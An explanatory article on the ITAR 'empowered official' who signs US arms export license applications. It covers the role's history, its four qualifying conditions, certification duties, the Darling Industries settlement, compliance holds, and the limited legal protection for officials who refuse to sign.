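# Empowered officials and personal accountability in export-control compliance

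## US arms export rules and the person who must sign

An empowered official is the employee of a US arms exporter who signs the company's requests for government permission to export. This person must know export law, may investigate any part of a proposed deal, and may refuse to sign without being penalized at work. The role addresses a problem in regulating companies, which is that knowledge of a deal is spread among many people. An engineer knows what the product can do, a salesperson knows the customer, and someone in shipping knows the route, so when an application turns out to be false, each of them may honestly have known only a part that was true. Requiring one informed person to sign each request makes that person answerable to the government for all of it.

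### What needs a license, and from whom

An export license is a government document that permits a particular item to go abroad. The arms rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of federal rules, define a license literally, as a document that bears the word "license" and permits the export, temporary import or brokering of a specific defense article or service. Brokering means arranging an arms deal for other parties.

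The Arms Export Control Act (AECA) gives the President the power to require export licenses. The President delegated that power to the Secretary of State, whose department carries out the statute through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) rules on applications and brings civil cases against violators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026).

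A defense article is anything on the US Munitions List, which forms part 121 of the ITAR and covers items from firearms to warships. Under the current definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, the term also includes models and mockups that reveal technical data, as well as castings and other unfinished products that have reached a recognizable stage of manufacture. The definition of technical data that State published in the Federal Register (1993) covers information needed to design, build, operate or repair a defense article, such as blueprints, drawings, photographs and instructions. It excludes general scientific principles taught in universities and anything already public. Disclosing technical data to a foreign person counts as an export, even if it happens within a single office in the United States.

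A separate set of rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers goods with both civil and military uses, along with certain military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs and enforces these rules, which cover AI chips. The list on which an item appears determines whether State or Commerce controls it, regardless of how the buyer plans to use it. An exporter who sells a Munitions List item for a purely civilian purpose therefore still needs State's permission. An exporter who cannot tell which list applies can ask DDTC for a ruling.

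The boundary between the State Department's and Commerce's control lists can change. In 2013 the two departments revised their lists together so that items could move from one to the other without a gap in coverage (State Department, 2013). An item that moves to Commerce no longer requires an empowered official, since that role is part of the ITAR.

Before applying for a license under ITAR, a company must register with DDTC, and it must renew the registration every year. It files the application through DDTC's online portal, and DDTC checks that the filer is eligible and the application is complete. State's regional and policy bureaus consider foreign policy, a Defense Department agency assesses the technology, and some cases must go to Congress before DDTC can approve them. DDTC then approves the request, approves it with conditions, denies it, or returns it "without action", in which case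 the applicant can correct and resubmit it. Agreements to train a foreign customer or to let a foreign firm manufacture a US design go through the same review, and the empowered official signs those requests too. Exemptions allow some transfers, including certain ones to Britain and Australia, without a license application for the official to sign.

DDTC can check on a foreign buyer before it decides on an application. But its reviewers start from what the applicant has told them, so it matters who inside the company vouched for that information.

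### From "responsible official" to section 120.67

The signature requirement is older than the empowered official. The Code of Federal Regulations' *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1992) required every application to be signed by "a responsible official who is a U.S. person" and whom the registered company had empowered to sign. (For individuals, "U.S. person" means mainly citizens and permanent residents.) The State Department issued that section in December 1984 and last amended it in October 1989, so the phrase was in force by October 1989 at the latest. The 1992 definitions have no entry for "responsible official", so a company could satisfy the signature rule by authorizing somebody regardless of what that person knew about the law or the deal.

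On July 22, 1993, the State Department published its first substantial revision of the ITAR since 1984. The revision removed the phrase "responsible official" from the signature rule and added section 120.25, which defined the "empowered official". The company still had to authorize the signer, but now had to do so in writing. The signer now also had to hold a position of some authority, understand the law, and have independent power to inquire and to refuse to sign.

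State gave no reason in the notice for adding the empowered official. The preamble to the Federal Register text goes through the definitions one by one and flags several as new, but it jumps from section 120.23, on distribution agreements, to section 120.28, on forms. State had written that it was noting the sections with "substantive changes", which would imply that adding the empowered official was not a substantive change. The text of the rule seems to contradict that, because someone who refused to sign in August 1993 had protection under the signature rule that they would not have had in June.

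We therefore have to work out the purpose from the wording. The rule lets the signer question the transaction and check the facts, and it bars any "adverse recourse" against a signer who refuses. These provisions would make little sense for a clerk who only passes on what others have prepared. The most likely interpretation, though it is only an inference, is that the State Department wanted signers to understand what they were signing and expected some employers to pressure them.

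Twenty years later, State extended the definition to brokers. Congress had amended the AECA in 1996 to regulate brokering, and State had added rules the following year. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013), in force from October 25 of that year, rewrote those rules and added "brokering activity" to the exports and temporary imports that an empowered official may look into. A new paragraph allowed a foreign broker to have a foreign empowered official if that person meets the other conditions. Of the 31 parties that commented on the proposal, 27 were worried about who would count as a broker or what would count as brokering. State's account of the comments does not mention the empowered official.

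The most recent change moved the definition of "empowered official" to a new section. In March 2022 the State Department (2022) reorganized part 120 of the ITAR, gathering scattered definitions in one place and grouping them by subject because it considered alphabetical order unnecessary now that readers search electronically. The definition has been in section 120.67 since September 6 of that year, and documents from before the move cite section 120.25. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Empowered official* (2022) matches the 2021 wording except for punctuation and a few connecting words.

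### The size of the system

The State Department authorized $226.8 billion of private arms sales in fiscal 2025, 13% more than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service. The goods delivered under these authorizations may be worth less.

Counts of companies and applications are patchier. Several of the official ones are estimates that the State Department publishes when it revises or extends a form. In April 2026 it estimated that its form for disclosing violations had 14,500 "respondents" and that it would receive 600 disclosures a year, each taking about ten hours to prepare. The notice describes the respondents as exporters, importers and brokers who have committed a violation, but with only 600 reports expected, the 14,500 figure is very unlikely to be a count of violators. It looks more like the number of registered firms, though State does not call it that. In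 January 2023 State estimated 12,500 respondents and the same 600 disclosures. Since the disclosure estimate did not change while the number of respondents grew by 16%, it is probably a planning figure carried over from one notice to the next, and it is useful only as an order of magnitude.

For license applications there is one small official number and one partial picture. The State Department (2026) expects 280 applications a year on the form for classified items, at half an hour each to fill in. The partial picture concerns South Korea, and comes from Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025). Mike Vaccaro, the State Department official in charge of defense trade controls, said that DDTC had received nearly 3,000 applications for the country in three years, worth almost $8 billion, and had approved about 82% of them. It denied three.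 It returned almost all the others because they were incomplete or because DDTC needed more information. (The newsletter gives that remainder as 28%, presumably a slip for 18%.)

By those numbers, State returned about 500 applications because the applicant had not supplied everything required, and refused three outright. South Korea is a close ally, so the approval rate will not carry over to more doubtful destinations. But in these cases, most unsuccessful applications failed because of defective paperwork, which a careful signer can do something about.

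For comparison, BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 on the Commerce side.

### How a civil case runs

A civil case can begin when a company finds a possible violation and reports it to DDTC, which is called a voluntary disclosure. According to PolicyRisk's *State Department Seeks Comments on Arms Export Violation Reporting Form* (2026), a summary of the April notice, DDTC may treat a disclosure as grounds for a lighter penalty and may hold a failure to report against the company. An unreported violation may also end up with the Justice Department.

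If DDTC decides to pursue the case formally, it must get the agreement of State's legal office before serving a charging letter, which sets out the facts and the rules it believes the respondent broke. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative Procedures*, the respondent has 30 days to answer, and DDTC takes silence as an admission. The respondent may demand a hearing before an administrative law judge, who can dismiss charges that lack evidence. If the judge finds a violation, the judge's recommendation is only advisory. The Assistant Secretary of State for Political-Military Affairs reviews the record and decides the outcome, which may be a civil penalty or debarment (a ban on taking part in ITAR-controlled exports). An appeal goes to an Under Secretary of State, whose decision is final, and the order stays in effect during the appeal.

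Every official in that chain belongs to the State Department or was appointed by it. State also treats arms export control as a foreign affairs function outside the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute courts ordinarily use to review agency actions. Respondents therefore have good reason to settle.

Settlement follows a shorter procedure. DDTC prepares a proposed charging letter listing the violations it would allege, and the respondent signs a consent agreement accepting a penalty and required reforms without a hearing. If this happens before DDTC has served a formal charging letter, no judge reviews the case. The Assistant Secretary signs the agreement and the order, after which nobody may reopen or appeal the matter. The papers in a case settled this way therefore show what DDTC alleged and what the respondent was willing to accept, but the allegations are not findings because no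 judge has tested them.

A respondent can be an individual. The word "person" in the ITAR covers human beings as well as companies, and the rules on serving a charging letter allow DDTC to leave the letter at the respondent's home with another resident "of suitable age and discretion".

The Justice Department brings criminal prosecutions in federal court, where prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the violation was willful, meaning that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. DDTC can impose a civil penalty without proving willfulness, but it cannot send anyone to prison. The same conduct can lead to both kinds of case. A criminal charge also affects licensing before any verdict. In its 2013 rule, the State Department confirmed that anyone facing a charge under the criminal statutes listed in the ITAR is generally ineligible to take part in the activities that the ITAR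 regulate.

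## How an empowered official is appointed and what the signature certifies

The applicant, meaning the company or person asking for the license, picks its own empowered official. The export lawyer David Glynn (2019) points out in *Is Your ITAR Empowered Official Qualified?* that DDTC prescribes no training program, curriculum or certification process for the job. The only screening comes from the definition in section 120.67 of the ITAR, which sets four conditions that an empowered official must all meet.

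### The four conditions

The first condition is that an empowered official must be a US person whom the applicant or one of its subsidiaries employs directly, in a position "having authority for policy or management within the applicant organization". The direct-employment requirement excludes outside consultants and lawyers, although they may prepare the papers. The US-person requirement excludes an engineer who is in the country on a temporary work visa. A junior clerk would lack the necessary authority, but a compliance specialist who writes the company's export policy could qualify without supervising anybody, because authority for policy is enough. Read literally, the condition also excludes an employee of the applicant's parent company, which would be awkward for a corporate group that runs its export compliance from headquarters.

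Under the second condition, the applicant must have authorized the person in writing to sign license applications and other requests for approval. A manager who has signed for years by custom, without written authorization, does not qualify. This is probably the easiest condition to meet, since the definition does not require specific wording or require the company to send the document to DDTC.

The third condition is that the official must understand the "various export control statutes and regulations", which presumably include the Commerce Department's rules as well as the ITAR. The official must also understand the criminal, civil and administrative penalties for breaking the arms rules. A vice president chosen purely for seniority would not meet this condition. In a small firm it can conflict with the first condition, because the only employee who has read the export regulations may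 have no say in how the business runs.

Finally, the official must have independent authority to do three things: inquire into any aspect of the proposed deal, verify that it is legal and that the information going to the government is accurate, and refuse to sign without being penalized. An employee who must sign whatever a superior tells them to does not qualify. Glynn also advises against choosing someone from logistics or shipping, as some companies do, because those departments' job is to ship products quickly.

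The definition gives the official authority to verify but does not require the official to use it. Someone who holds all the necessary powers but signs without reading would still meet the fourth condition. Any pressure to read the papers must come from elsewhere, mainly from what the signer certifies and the penalties for false statements.

### The certification that goes with an application

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles* requires a certification by an empowered official with every license application. The four main application forms are the DSP-5 for permanent exports, the DSP-73 for temporary exports, the DSP-61 for temporary imports, and the DSP-85 for anything classified. Section 126.13 of the Code, *Required information*, specifies what the certification letter must contain. It also requires the letter with requests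 to approve or amend an agreement with a foreign firm and requests to pass goods on to a new foreign user.

Section 126.13 has kept some older language, calling for a letter from "a responsible official empowered by the applicant". That phrase was still in the official print of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), 24 years after State replaced "responsible official" in the signature rule. The rule on applications refers to section 126.13 and uses the newer term, "empowered official", so the two terms must mean the same person.

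In the letter, the signer has to state:

- whether the applicant, any of its senior officers or any member of its board faces a charge for, or has a conviction for, violating certain US criminal statutes;
- whether the applicant or any of those people is ineligible to contract with a US government agency or to receive an arms export or import license from one;
- whether, "to the best of the applicant's knowledge", any party to the export has such a conviction or is ineligible in the same way;
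- whether the signer is a US citizen, national or permanent resident, or belongs to one of two narrow groups of foreign signers.

The list of criminal statutes in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and Definitions* has 17 entries, ranging from the AECA to laws on espionage, sabotage and foreign bribery.

Only the statement about other parties to the export has a knowledge qualifier. The first two statements are unqualified, even though a signer can hardly know firsthand whether a board member is facing charges and will have to ask. The qualifier also refers to what the *applicant* knows. If a salesperson has heard that the customer has a conviction, the company arguably knows it too, even if the official who signs the letter does not. An official who wants to sign safely therefore has to ask colleagues across the company.

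None of these statements concerns the product, the destination or the use, so the letter could be entirely true even if the application misdescribed the goods. Two other provisions cover the application's accuracy. The application form has its own signature block, in which the signer warrants that the statements in the form are true, with no exception for honest ignorance. Section 127.2, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations and Penalties*, also makes it unlawful to use an export document that contains a false statement or omits a material fact. The section's list of export documents includes purchase orders, invoices and certificates of use as well as the application, so an applicant may be held responsible for a false statement that its customer wrote.

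### The certification that goes with a voluntary disclosure

The ITAR also gives the empowered official a role after a possible violation. A company that discovers one should notify DDTC immediately and then has 60 calendar days to send a full disclosure. If it needs longer, an empowered official or a senior officer may request an extension in writing, explaining which facts are missing and why. DDTC may require that person to certify that the full disclosure will arrive by a particular date.

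The full disclosure needs a certification that everything in it is "true and correct to the best of that person's knowledge and belief". This covers far more than the section 126.13 letter, including every representation the company makes about the violation, but the standard is less strict, so an official who certifies a mistaken account in good faith has not certified falsely. The standard is less strict because disclosures can involve judgment and unresolved questions. According to the Department of State's *Instructions for Form DS-7787*, the form for disclosures, several fields call for the submitter's own judgment, such as which type of violation occurred. A company may use the form even if, after a full investigation, it still cannot tell whether it broke the rules.

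Outside counsel may submit the form, but an empowered official or a senior officer, such as the chief executive or general counsel, should certify it. DDTC may insist on the senior officer for a major violation, a systemic pattern, or a company without an effective compliance program. This seems sensible because the empowered official in a badly run company may be among those involved. The disclosure must identify everyone known or suspected to be involved and explain why the violation happened, so that official would be certifying an account of their own mistakes.

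An empowered official cannot make a voluntary disclosure alone, because DDTC treats a disclosure as voluntary only if the company's senior management knew of it and authorized it. The official can still report a violation to the government against the chief executive's wishes, but the company would not receive credit toward a lighter penalty.

### A worked example

Suppose a manufacturer in Oregon makes a thermal camera for armored vehicles. A Canadian vehicle builder orders 60 of them at $10,000 each, $600,000 in all, for vehicles it is making for the Canadian army. Part 126 of the ITAR contains exemptions for Canada (Code of Federal Regulations 2022, contents list), but assume the manufacturer has checked them and its camera does not qualify.

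The company starts with classification. Many thermal cameras fall under the Commerce Department's rules, so someone has to compare this one with the Munitions List. The rules require them to use the camera's general characteristics to find the right category first, then try to match its particular features to an entry. If no entry names the camera, it may fall under a catch-all paragraph for things "specially designed" for military equipment, which has its own exclusions. If one entry names the camera and another covers it only as "specially designed", the named entry governs. The official can make this comparison personally, but needs the engineers to supply the sensor's resolution and the history of the design. If doubt remains, the company can ask DDTC for a ruling. DDTC gives a preliminary response within ten working days of a complete request, and the company can request expedited processing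 if it has no final answer after 45 days.

The application must also give the complete names and addresses of all US consignors, freight forwarders and foreign consignees, and only parties named on the license may handle the shipment. The sales department supplies most of the names. The official can check them against the State Department's published debarments and look up court records.

End use is harder to check. The company must determine the specific end user, end use and destination before it applies, and under the regulations it is expected to review all readily available information, including public sources. The country on the application must be where the goods will finally be used. The official might read in the trade press that the Canadian builder has just won an order from a country in the Middle East, although the purchase order lists only Canada. If a dozen of the 60 cameras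 are for that other customer, the application is wrong, and the official can find out only by asking the builder and deciding whether to believe the answer.

Then the official assembles the documents. The form must have an entry in every block, and DDTC does not accept "Not Applicable" or "See Attached". The purchase order and technical brochures go with it. If the camera's entry on the Munitions List has an asterisk, the camera is "significant military equipment", and the application also needs a Form DSP-83. On that form the Canadian builder, the end user and the applicant promise that the cameras will not go to anyone else, or leave the country named, without the State Department's written approval.

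Because the sale is for a foreign army and is worth at least $500,000, the application must also include a statement about political contributions, fees and commissions. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (2026), a proposed rule on which comments closed in August, would move these payments from the application to an annual report and raise the threshold to $1 million, which is more than this order is worth. State proposed the change because applicants have been reporting estimates of payments that depend on a license they do not yet have, and sometimes have not indicated whether they had paid a fee or only offered it. The person signing the application cannot verify the estimated payments because they have not yet been made.

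The official signs once all this is available, and the company submits the application electronically. The ITAR does not specify who checks what, but a company like this one might divide the work as follows.

| Matter | Who supplies the facts | What the official can check in person |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of the camera | Engineers | Whether the specifications match an entry on the list, though not easily whether the specifications are right |
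| Parties to the export | Sales staff, freight forwarder | Names against debarment notices and court records |
| End user and end use | The Canadian builder | The purchase order, public reports and the builder's answers to questions |
| Commissions and contributions | Sales and finance staff, sales agents | The company's accounts, but not an agent's |
| Charges against the company's officers | The officers themselves | Court records |
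| The signer's own status | The signer | All of it |

The official has firsthand knowledge only of the item in the last row. For everything else, the signature relies on facts supplied by other people, and its value depends on how hard the official questioned them.

If DDTC grants the license, it lasts four years or until the company has shipped the full quantity or value. The company or its agent must file the details of each truckload with US Customs at least eight hours before the truck leaves. The official does not have to sign those filings, so if the buyer changes its plans in the third year, the official who vouched for the original plan may never find out.

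### Exports that never reach the signer

An exporter using an exemption does not submit a license application, so there is no application for an empowered official to certify. Under one exemption, an exporter may send spare parts worth up to $500 per transaction to a previously approved user, up to 24 times a year, by citing the exemption on the shipping papers. Another covers foreign-owned equipment that enters the United States for repair and returns to the country it came from within four years. In both cases the exporter or an agent, often a freight forwarder, files the details with Customs, and no empowered official has to sign. A third exemption covers hardware that a company ships under an agreement DDTC has already approved. An empowered official signed the request for that agreement but does not sign for the individual shipments.

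This gap is limited because State has kept the more dangerous exports out of it. The general exemptions for unclassified goods do not apply to significant military equipment, items under the international missile technology regime, sales that require notice to Congress, or embargoed countries. An exporter who claims an exemption must still determine the end user beforehand, but no named person has to state that this was done.

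Wrong classification is a more serious problem because it has no such limits. If someone in the company wrongly decides that a product is an ordinary commercial item, it ships under the Commerce Department's rules, quite possibly without a license. Nobody prepares an application, so the empowered official has nothing to refuse. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$200 million penalty for hundreds of export violations* summarizes the aerospace company RTX's settlement with the State Department over 750 alleged violations, some of which arose because RTX had not correctly established which rules applied to its products. State suspended half of the penalty on condition that the company spend the money on compliance.

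### The Darling Industries case

In February 2019 Darling Industries of Tucson, Arizona, settled a much smaller case that involved both wrong classification and an unfit signer. Its subsidiary R.E. Darling, which made specialty rubber and composite products, had sent an aerospace company in Canada thousands of pounds of a Kevlar-filled rubber compound that insulates missile cases and rocket motors. According to *Un-Empowered Official* (2019), an account of the case by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, the sales associate who handled the exports believed the compound was commercial and shipped it as "No License Required" under the EAR. The Canadian company used it in rocket motors for NASA.

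The subsidiary had also exported breathing hoses for military aircraft without permission. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Menendez Puts Hold on USML Firearms Rules* (2019), which quotes DDTC's proposed charging letter, reports that 1,003 hoses went to Britain and 14 to Italy. The charges covered February 2012 to March 2014. None of the sales staff responsible for the hoses knew that the ITAR applied to them, and none had received ITAR training. The company had no documented compliance program and no procedure for working out which agency controlled a product. According to the charging letter, staff relied "on personal knowledge or on the customer" instead.

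R.E. Darling had an empowered official on paper. DDTC alleged that this person had no authority over policy or management and "did not understand the provisions and requirements" of the export laws, which would fail the first and third conditions. The company had given the official no ITAR training. Glynn reports a further allegation that the license applications this official wrote and signed showed a poor understanding of licensing. DDTC blamed these shortcomings for the company's repeated failure to comply with the terms of its licenses.

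An outside consulting firm reviewed the compliance program and reported "decades of systematic, reoccurring violations". The company then waited 22 months before telling DDTC. ArentFox Schiff's *Why Your ITAR Empowered Official Truly Has to be Empowered* treats the delay as a primary reason DDTC pursued a consent agreement, given that the goods had gone to allies and did little harm to national security. The charging letter supports at least a weaker version of that view, since DDTC counted the disclosure in the company's favor and the delay against it. The Department of State's public announcement (2019) mentions the disclosure but not the delay.

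One of DDTC's six charges against Darling was for appointing an empowered official who did not meet the definition. ArentFox Schiff describes this as a new issue for DDTC to highlight. DDTC based the charge on section 127.1(b)(1), which makes it unlawful to violate any rule in the ITAR, a slightly odd fit because section 120.67 only defines a term. Glynn and the law firm Wiggin and Dana both write that companies must appoint an official to oversee their ITAR activities, but the definition mentions signing and inquiring and has no general duty of oversight. The charge makes better sense alongside the rule on applications. If every application needs a certification by an empowered official, then an application signed by someone who fails the definition does not have one. Darling settled, so no judge ruled on the theory.

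The penalty was $400,000. State suspended $200,000 on condition that Darling spend it on compliance measures, and counted suitable spending the company had already made. During the 18-month agreement, Darling had to appoint an internal special compliance officer, undergo an external audit, and review the classification of everything it made. DDTC did not charge some further violations because the company had made disclosures, begun its own reforms, and signed a tolling agreement, which pauses the government's deadline for bringing a case. State also decided not to debar the company.

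All six charges were against the company, including the one over the official's appointment. That seems fair to the official, whom the company had neither trained nor given any power. It also makes the case weak evidence about personal accountability.

A better signer probably would not have stopped the shipments. The rubber compound went to Canada without an application, so even a brilliant lawyer would have had nothing to sign or refuse. The condition that would have helped is authority over policy. An official with that authority could have trained the sales staff and made them send every product for classification before quoting a price, and the compound would then have reached someone who could recognize it.

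## Refusing to sign and stopping a shipment

To stop Darling's rubber compound, someone would have needed authority over the goods themselves. Under *22 CFR 120.67* of the Code of Federal Regulations, an empowered official can inquire into a deal, verify the facts and refuse to sign, but the section doesn't mention holding goods in a warehouse. Lawyers sometimes write as if the role includes that authority by definition. ArentFox Schiff, for example, lists the ability to "hold, question, and ultimately stop a transaction" among the requirements of the role.

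The law firm's reading is good advice, because the power to verify a deal does little good if the goods ship regardless of what the official finds. But a company would still satisfy section 120.67 as written if it let its official ask questions and refuse to sign, but left the final decision on shipments to the shipping department.

### What a refusal can stop

Refusing to sign keeps goods in the country only if they need a license that the company does not yet have. Exporting them without one is unlawful under 22 CFR Part 127, so an unsigned application blocks the sale as long as the company obeys the law. Once DDTC has granted the license, the official at the Oregon camera manufacturer has no application left to refuse, even on learning in the license's third year that a dozen cameras are really going to the Middle East.

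Part 127 still gives the official a reason to act. It forbids anyone to knowingly or willfully "permit" a violation, which fits an official who knows the cameras are being diverted and could stop them but lets them leave. The word applies much less clearly to an official with no power over shipments. Gaining the power to stop goods therefore probably increases an official's personal risk for failing to use it, which gives officials a reason not to want that power.

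### Where the power to stop goods comes from

DDTC's December 2022 compliance guidelines come close to recommending that empowered officials have the power to stop shipments. According to Clifford Chance's *ITAR Compliance Programs* (2022), they advise companies to adopt procedures that detect, stop, investigate and report suspected violations immediately. This advice is for the company as a whole, and neither that paper nor Baker McKenzie's *DDTC Issues ITAR Compliance Program Guidelines* mentions a stop power for the empowered official. DDTC's older guidelines, *Compliance Programs*, called for companies to set out the duties and authority of their empowered officials in day-to-day export operations. A company that followed them had to decide whether its official could stop a shipment, but it could decide either way.

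The 2022 guidelines are not binding. Clifford Chance expects a company that ignores them to face closer scrutiny, and perhaps a larger fine, if DDTC later brings a case. That gives companies some reason to establish the authority to stop shipments, but it does not help an official who wants to stop one at a company that has not done so.

The clearest official advice comes from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose *Export Compliance Guidelines* call it "critical" to have a mechanism for stopping, holding and releasing questionable transactions. The guidelines are voluntary and concern the EAR, although BIS notes that companies can build other agencies' rules into the same program. BIS also suggests how compliance managers can answer executives who object that the EAR does not require a compliance program. The suggested answer does not dispute this, but describes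 the benefits of having a program and the consequences of missing the requirements that do exist.

A consent agreement could also create a power to stop shipments, since the company has to carry out whatever reforms it accepts. But it would bind only that company, and only while the agreement lasted.

For most exporters, the power to stop goods has to come from company policy. The letter appointing the official is the obvious place to grant it. The International Compliance Professionals Association's sample letter, *Empowered Official(s) Appointment*, requires the appointee to keep up with export laws and attend regular training. A company could add a sentence allowing the official to hold any shipment and saying who, if anyone, may overrule them. Without such a sentence, the official's control over goods depends on their seniority and on colleagues' willingness to listen.

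### How a compliance hold works

A compliance hold is an internal order that stops a shipment until someone has answered the export questions about it. The BIS guidelines cover most of the procedure. Suppose the Oregon manufacturer has adopted all their recommendations and has shipped 40 of its 60 cameras under a valid license.

A shipping clerk is preparing the next crate when the freight forwarder asks for plain labels and a route through a European port. The license names a Canadian end user, and the earlier crates went north by truck. BIS tells shipping staff to look out for unusual routes and labeling requests, and describes their checklist as the last line of defense against diversion. The company should already have screened the parties when the order came in and again before export, but checking names would not catch a strange route.

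The clerk places the hold. BIS recommends that all staff be able to place one, which makes sense here because the clerk has seen the forwarder's message and the empowered official has not.

The order system should then block further processing. BIS also recommends automatic holds in some cases, such as when a customer's name matches a government list or when nobody has yet determined whether the product needs a license. At our manufacturer, the system might prevent employees from printing a packing list or booking a truck. But the cameras would still be on a shelf, and a determined employee could load them by hand or re-enter the order under a new number. A software hold therefore works only if the warehouse will not release goods without approval in the system.

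The official then reviews the change, comparing the new route with the license, asking the forwarder who requested it, and asking the Canadian builder where the cameras are going. The explanation may be innocent if the builder has just moved its assembly line, but the company may still need DDTC's approval. The official records the answers because BIS recommends keeping a checklist on file for every order.

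Someone must then release the shipment or cancel it. BIS recommends written guidance on who has that authority. The power to place a hold and the power to lift one should be unequal, so that anyone can stop a shipment but only a few people can restart it. If the sales manager is one of those few, the hold may achieve only a short delay. BIS lists "Sales in charge of compliance" as an example of a conflict of interest, along with compliance staff who are too junior to reach senior management. (The Supermicro case, covered later, includes allegations that holds on AI servers were lifted improperly.)

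The guidance is least detailed on how to settle disagreements, such as when the official wants to cancel a shipment that the head of sales wants out by Friday. BIS lists an "escalation process" as a topic for staff training but does not describe one. It does warn against making the compliance official report to two departments, such as legal and operations, which could give contradictory orders. In Southern Illinois University's *Handling Export Violations and Taking Corrective Actions*, the director of export controls informs "the appropriate levels of management" of an investigation's results, depending on the situation. In a manufacturing company, the dispute would presumably go to the general counsel and then to the chief executive.

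The person at the top of that ladder can lift the hold. Section 120.67 does not require the company to tell DDTC that someone overruled the official, and the BIS guidelines do not recommend telling BIS. A log of who lifted each hold and why would at least let an auditor or investigator reconstruct the decision.

### Getting around a refusal

Refusing to sign an application is a stronger power than placing a hold, because the chief executive cannot simply cancel the refusal, but the company can look for another signature. Part 123 of the ITAR, as reproduced on the legal site Lexaris, requires only "an empowered official", who need not be the one who worked on the deal. The ICPA letter has room for several appointees, listed with the most senior first. A second official can cover for holidays and illness, but also gives an impatient manager somebody else to ask.

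The second official has the same right to refuse and takes on the same risk by signing. But section 120.67 does not require anyone to tell the second official, or DDTC, about the first refusal. If the first official refused because the end user looked false, the second might sign in good faith without hearing of the problem. If the government found out, the company might then be liable for omitting a material fact from the application. A company could close most of this gap with a simple rule requiring staff to record every refusal in writing and show it to whoever is asked to sign next.

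A senior executive could also become the second signer. A chief executive who is a US person already has authority over policy and can quickly arrange the written authorization. The harder condition to meet is understanding the export laws. After Darling, a company that appointed an executive who didn't understand them would risk being charged for the appointment itself.

Management could also avoid needing the signature by deciding that the shipment qualifies for an exemption, or that the product belongs on the Commerce Department's list after all. Either decision may be correct, but one made a day after the official refused to sign deserves a second look by someone outside the sales department.

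### "Without prejudice or other adverse recourse"

Section 120.67 requires that the official be able to refuse "without prejudice or other adverse recourse". "Prejudice" here must mean harm to the person who refuses, because the words "or other" make it one kind of adverse recourse. Lawyers often use "without prejudice" in a different sense, to mean that a party may try again later.

The ITAR says an empowered official may refuse to sign "without prejudice or other adverse recourse" but does not define that phrase. Dismissal and demotion would surely count. Smaller reprisals, such as a reduced bonus or a quiet transfer of signing authority to a more agreeable colleague, are harder to judge. The protection also covers only a refusal to sign a license application or another request for approval, so its literal terms would not cover an official fired for holding a licensed shipment or for reporting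 a violation to DDTC.

An official who does fall within them still has no remedy under the ITAR. The regulations have no procedure for complaining about retaliation and do not authorize DDTC to order reinstatement or back pay. A lawsuit based directly on section 120.67 would probably fail. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a regulation cannot create a private right to sue that Congress did not create, and the AECA does not expressly give dismissed officials one.

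DDTC could still act against the employer. Firing an official for refusing to sign is good evidence that the official never had independent authority, which would mean the company submitted its earlier applications without a valid empowered official. DDTC could bring the same kind of charge it brought against Darling, but it would first have to learn of the dismissal, and any penalty would go to the government. The clause is therefore better understood as a condition on the employer than as a right the employee can enforce.

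### Laws that might protect a dismissed official

The closest federal law, the Defense Contractor Whistleblower Protection Act, covers employees of defense contractors who disclose, among other things, a violation of law related to a federal contract. National Law Review's *Raytheon Whistleblower Obtains $1M in Special Damages* (2019) describes how it applied to Bruce Casias, a test engineer on an Air Force satellite program. In 2015 his supervisor told him to change failed test procedures from "incomplete" to "complete". Casias objected that this was unethical, but made the changes because he feared losing his job. Raytheon then reassigned him, cutting the number of people he supervised from 35 to two, and he resigned a few months later.

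Raytheon argued that the move was not retaliation because Casias's pay, benefits and title had stayed the same. The judge let the case go to trial and instructed the jury to consider whether the employer's action might well have dissuaded a reasonable employee from speaking up. The jury awarded Casias $43,000 in back pay and $1 million in damages. The same test would be a sensible way to read "adverse recourse", although no rule requires DDTC to use it.

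Casias won because he had raised concerns, even though he then did as he was told. An empowered official who declines to sign without explanation has disclosed nothing. Explaining the refusal in writing to the company's general counsel or compliance office would make a claim under this statute considerably stronger.

The larger gap is that many arms exports have nothing to do with a US government contract. The Oregon manufacturer is selling to a Canadian company that supplies the Canadian army. Even if the manufacturer has Pentagon contracts for other products, its official would struggle to show that a false statement about the Canadian sale was a violation related to one of those contracts.

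The False Claims Act, which penalizes fraud on the government, separately protects employees from retaliation. According to National Law Review, a whistleblower who combines it with the defense contractor statute may be able to recover double back pay. But the employee must have been trying to stop a fraud involving government money or property, and a false license application deceives the government without necessarily costing it anything.

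Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 law passed after the Enron accounting scandal, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report certain kinds of fraud or violations of securities rules. Export violations are not among them. An official might qualify for protection by reporting that the company was hiding a serious export violation from its shareholders, but that is different from refusing to sign. The law generally does not cover privately held manufacturers.

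State law may best protect an official who is fired for refusing to sign. Many states allow employees to sue if they were fired for refusing to break the law. The rules vary, and an employee may have to show that the act would have been illegal, but Section 120.67 allows an official to refuse because the facts are uncertain. An official who refused to sign because of doubts that turned out to be mistaken would have done the job properly and might still lose in state court.

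In a Tennessee case, allegations of export violations arose in an ordinary employment dispute. A security contractor fired an employee for allegedly falsifying time records, and the employee sued for wrongful termination, alleging that colleagues had done worse and kept their jobs. According to *Ex-Employee Accuses Security Company of ITAR Violations* (Burns, 2010), the complaint alleged that the company had asked staff to carry night-vision equipment in checked baggage, shipped shotguns to Iraq without licenses, and split up ammunition shipments to fit an exemption. The company denied the allegations and said that courts had dismissed two earlier suits making similar claims.

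More recently, a federal court in Hawaii refused to dismiss an information technology specialist's suit against BAE Systems. According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), he alleged that BAE fired him after he reported a security manager for improperly selling company equipment. The court held that he had adequately described protected disclosures and had first complained to the Inspector General, as the statute requires. The ruling did not establish that BAE had retaliated.

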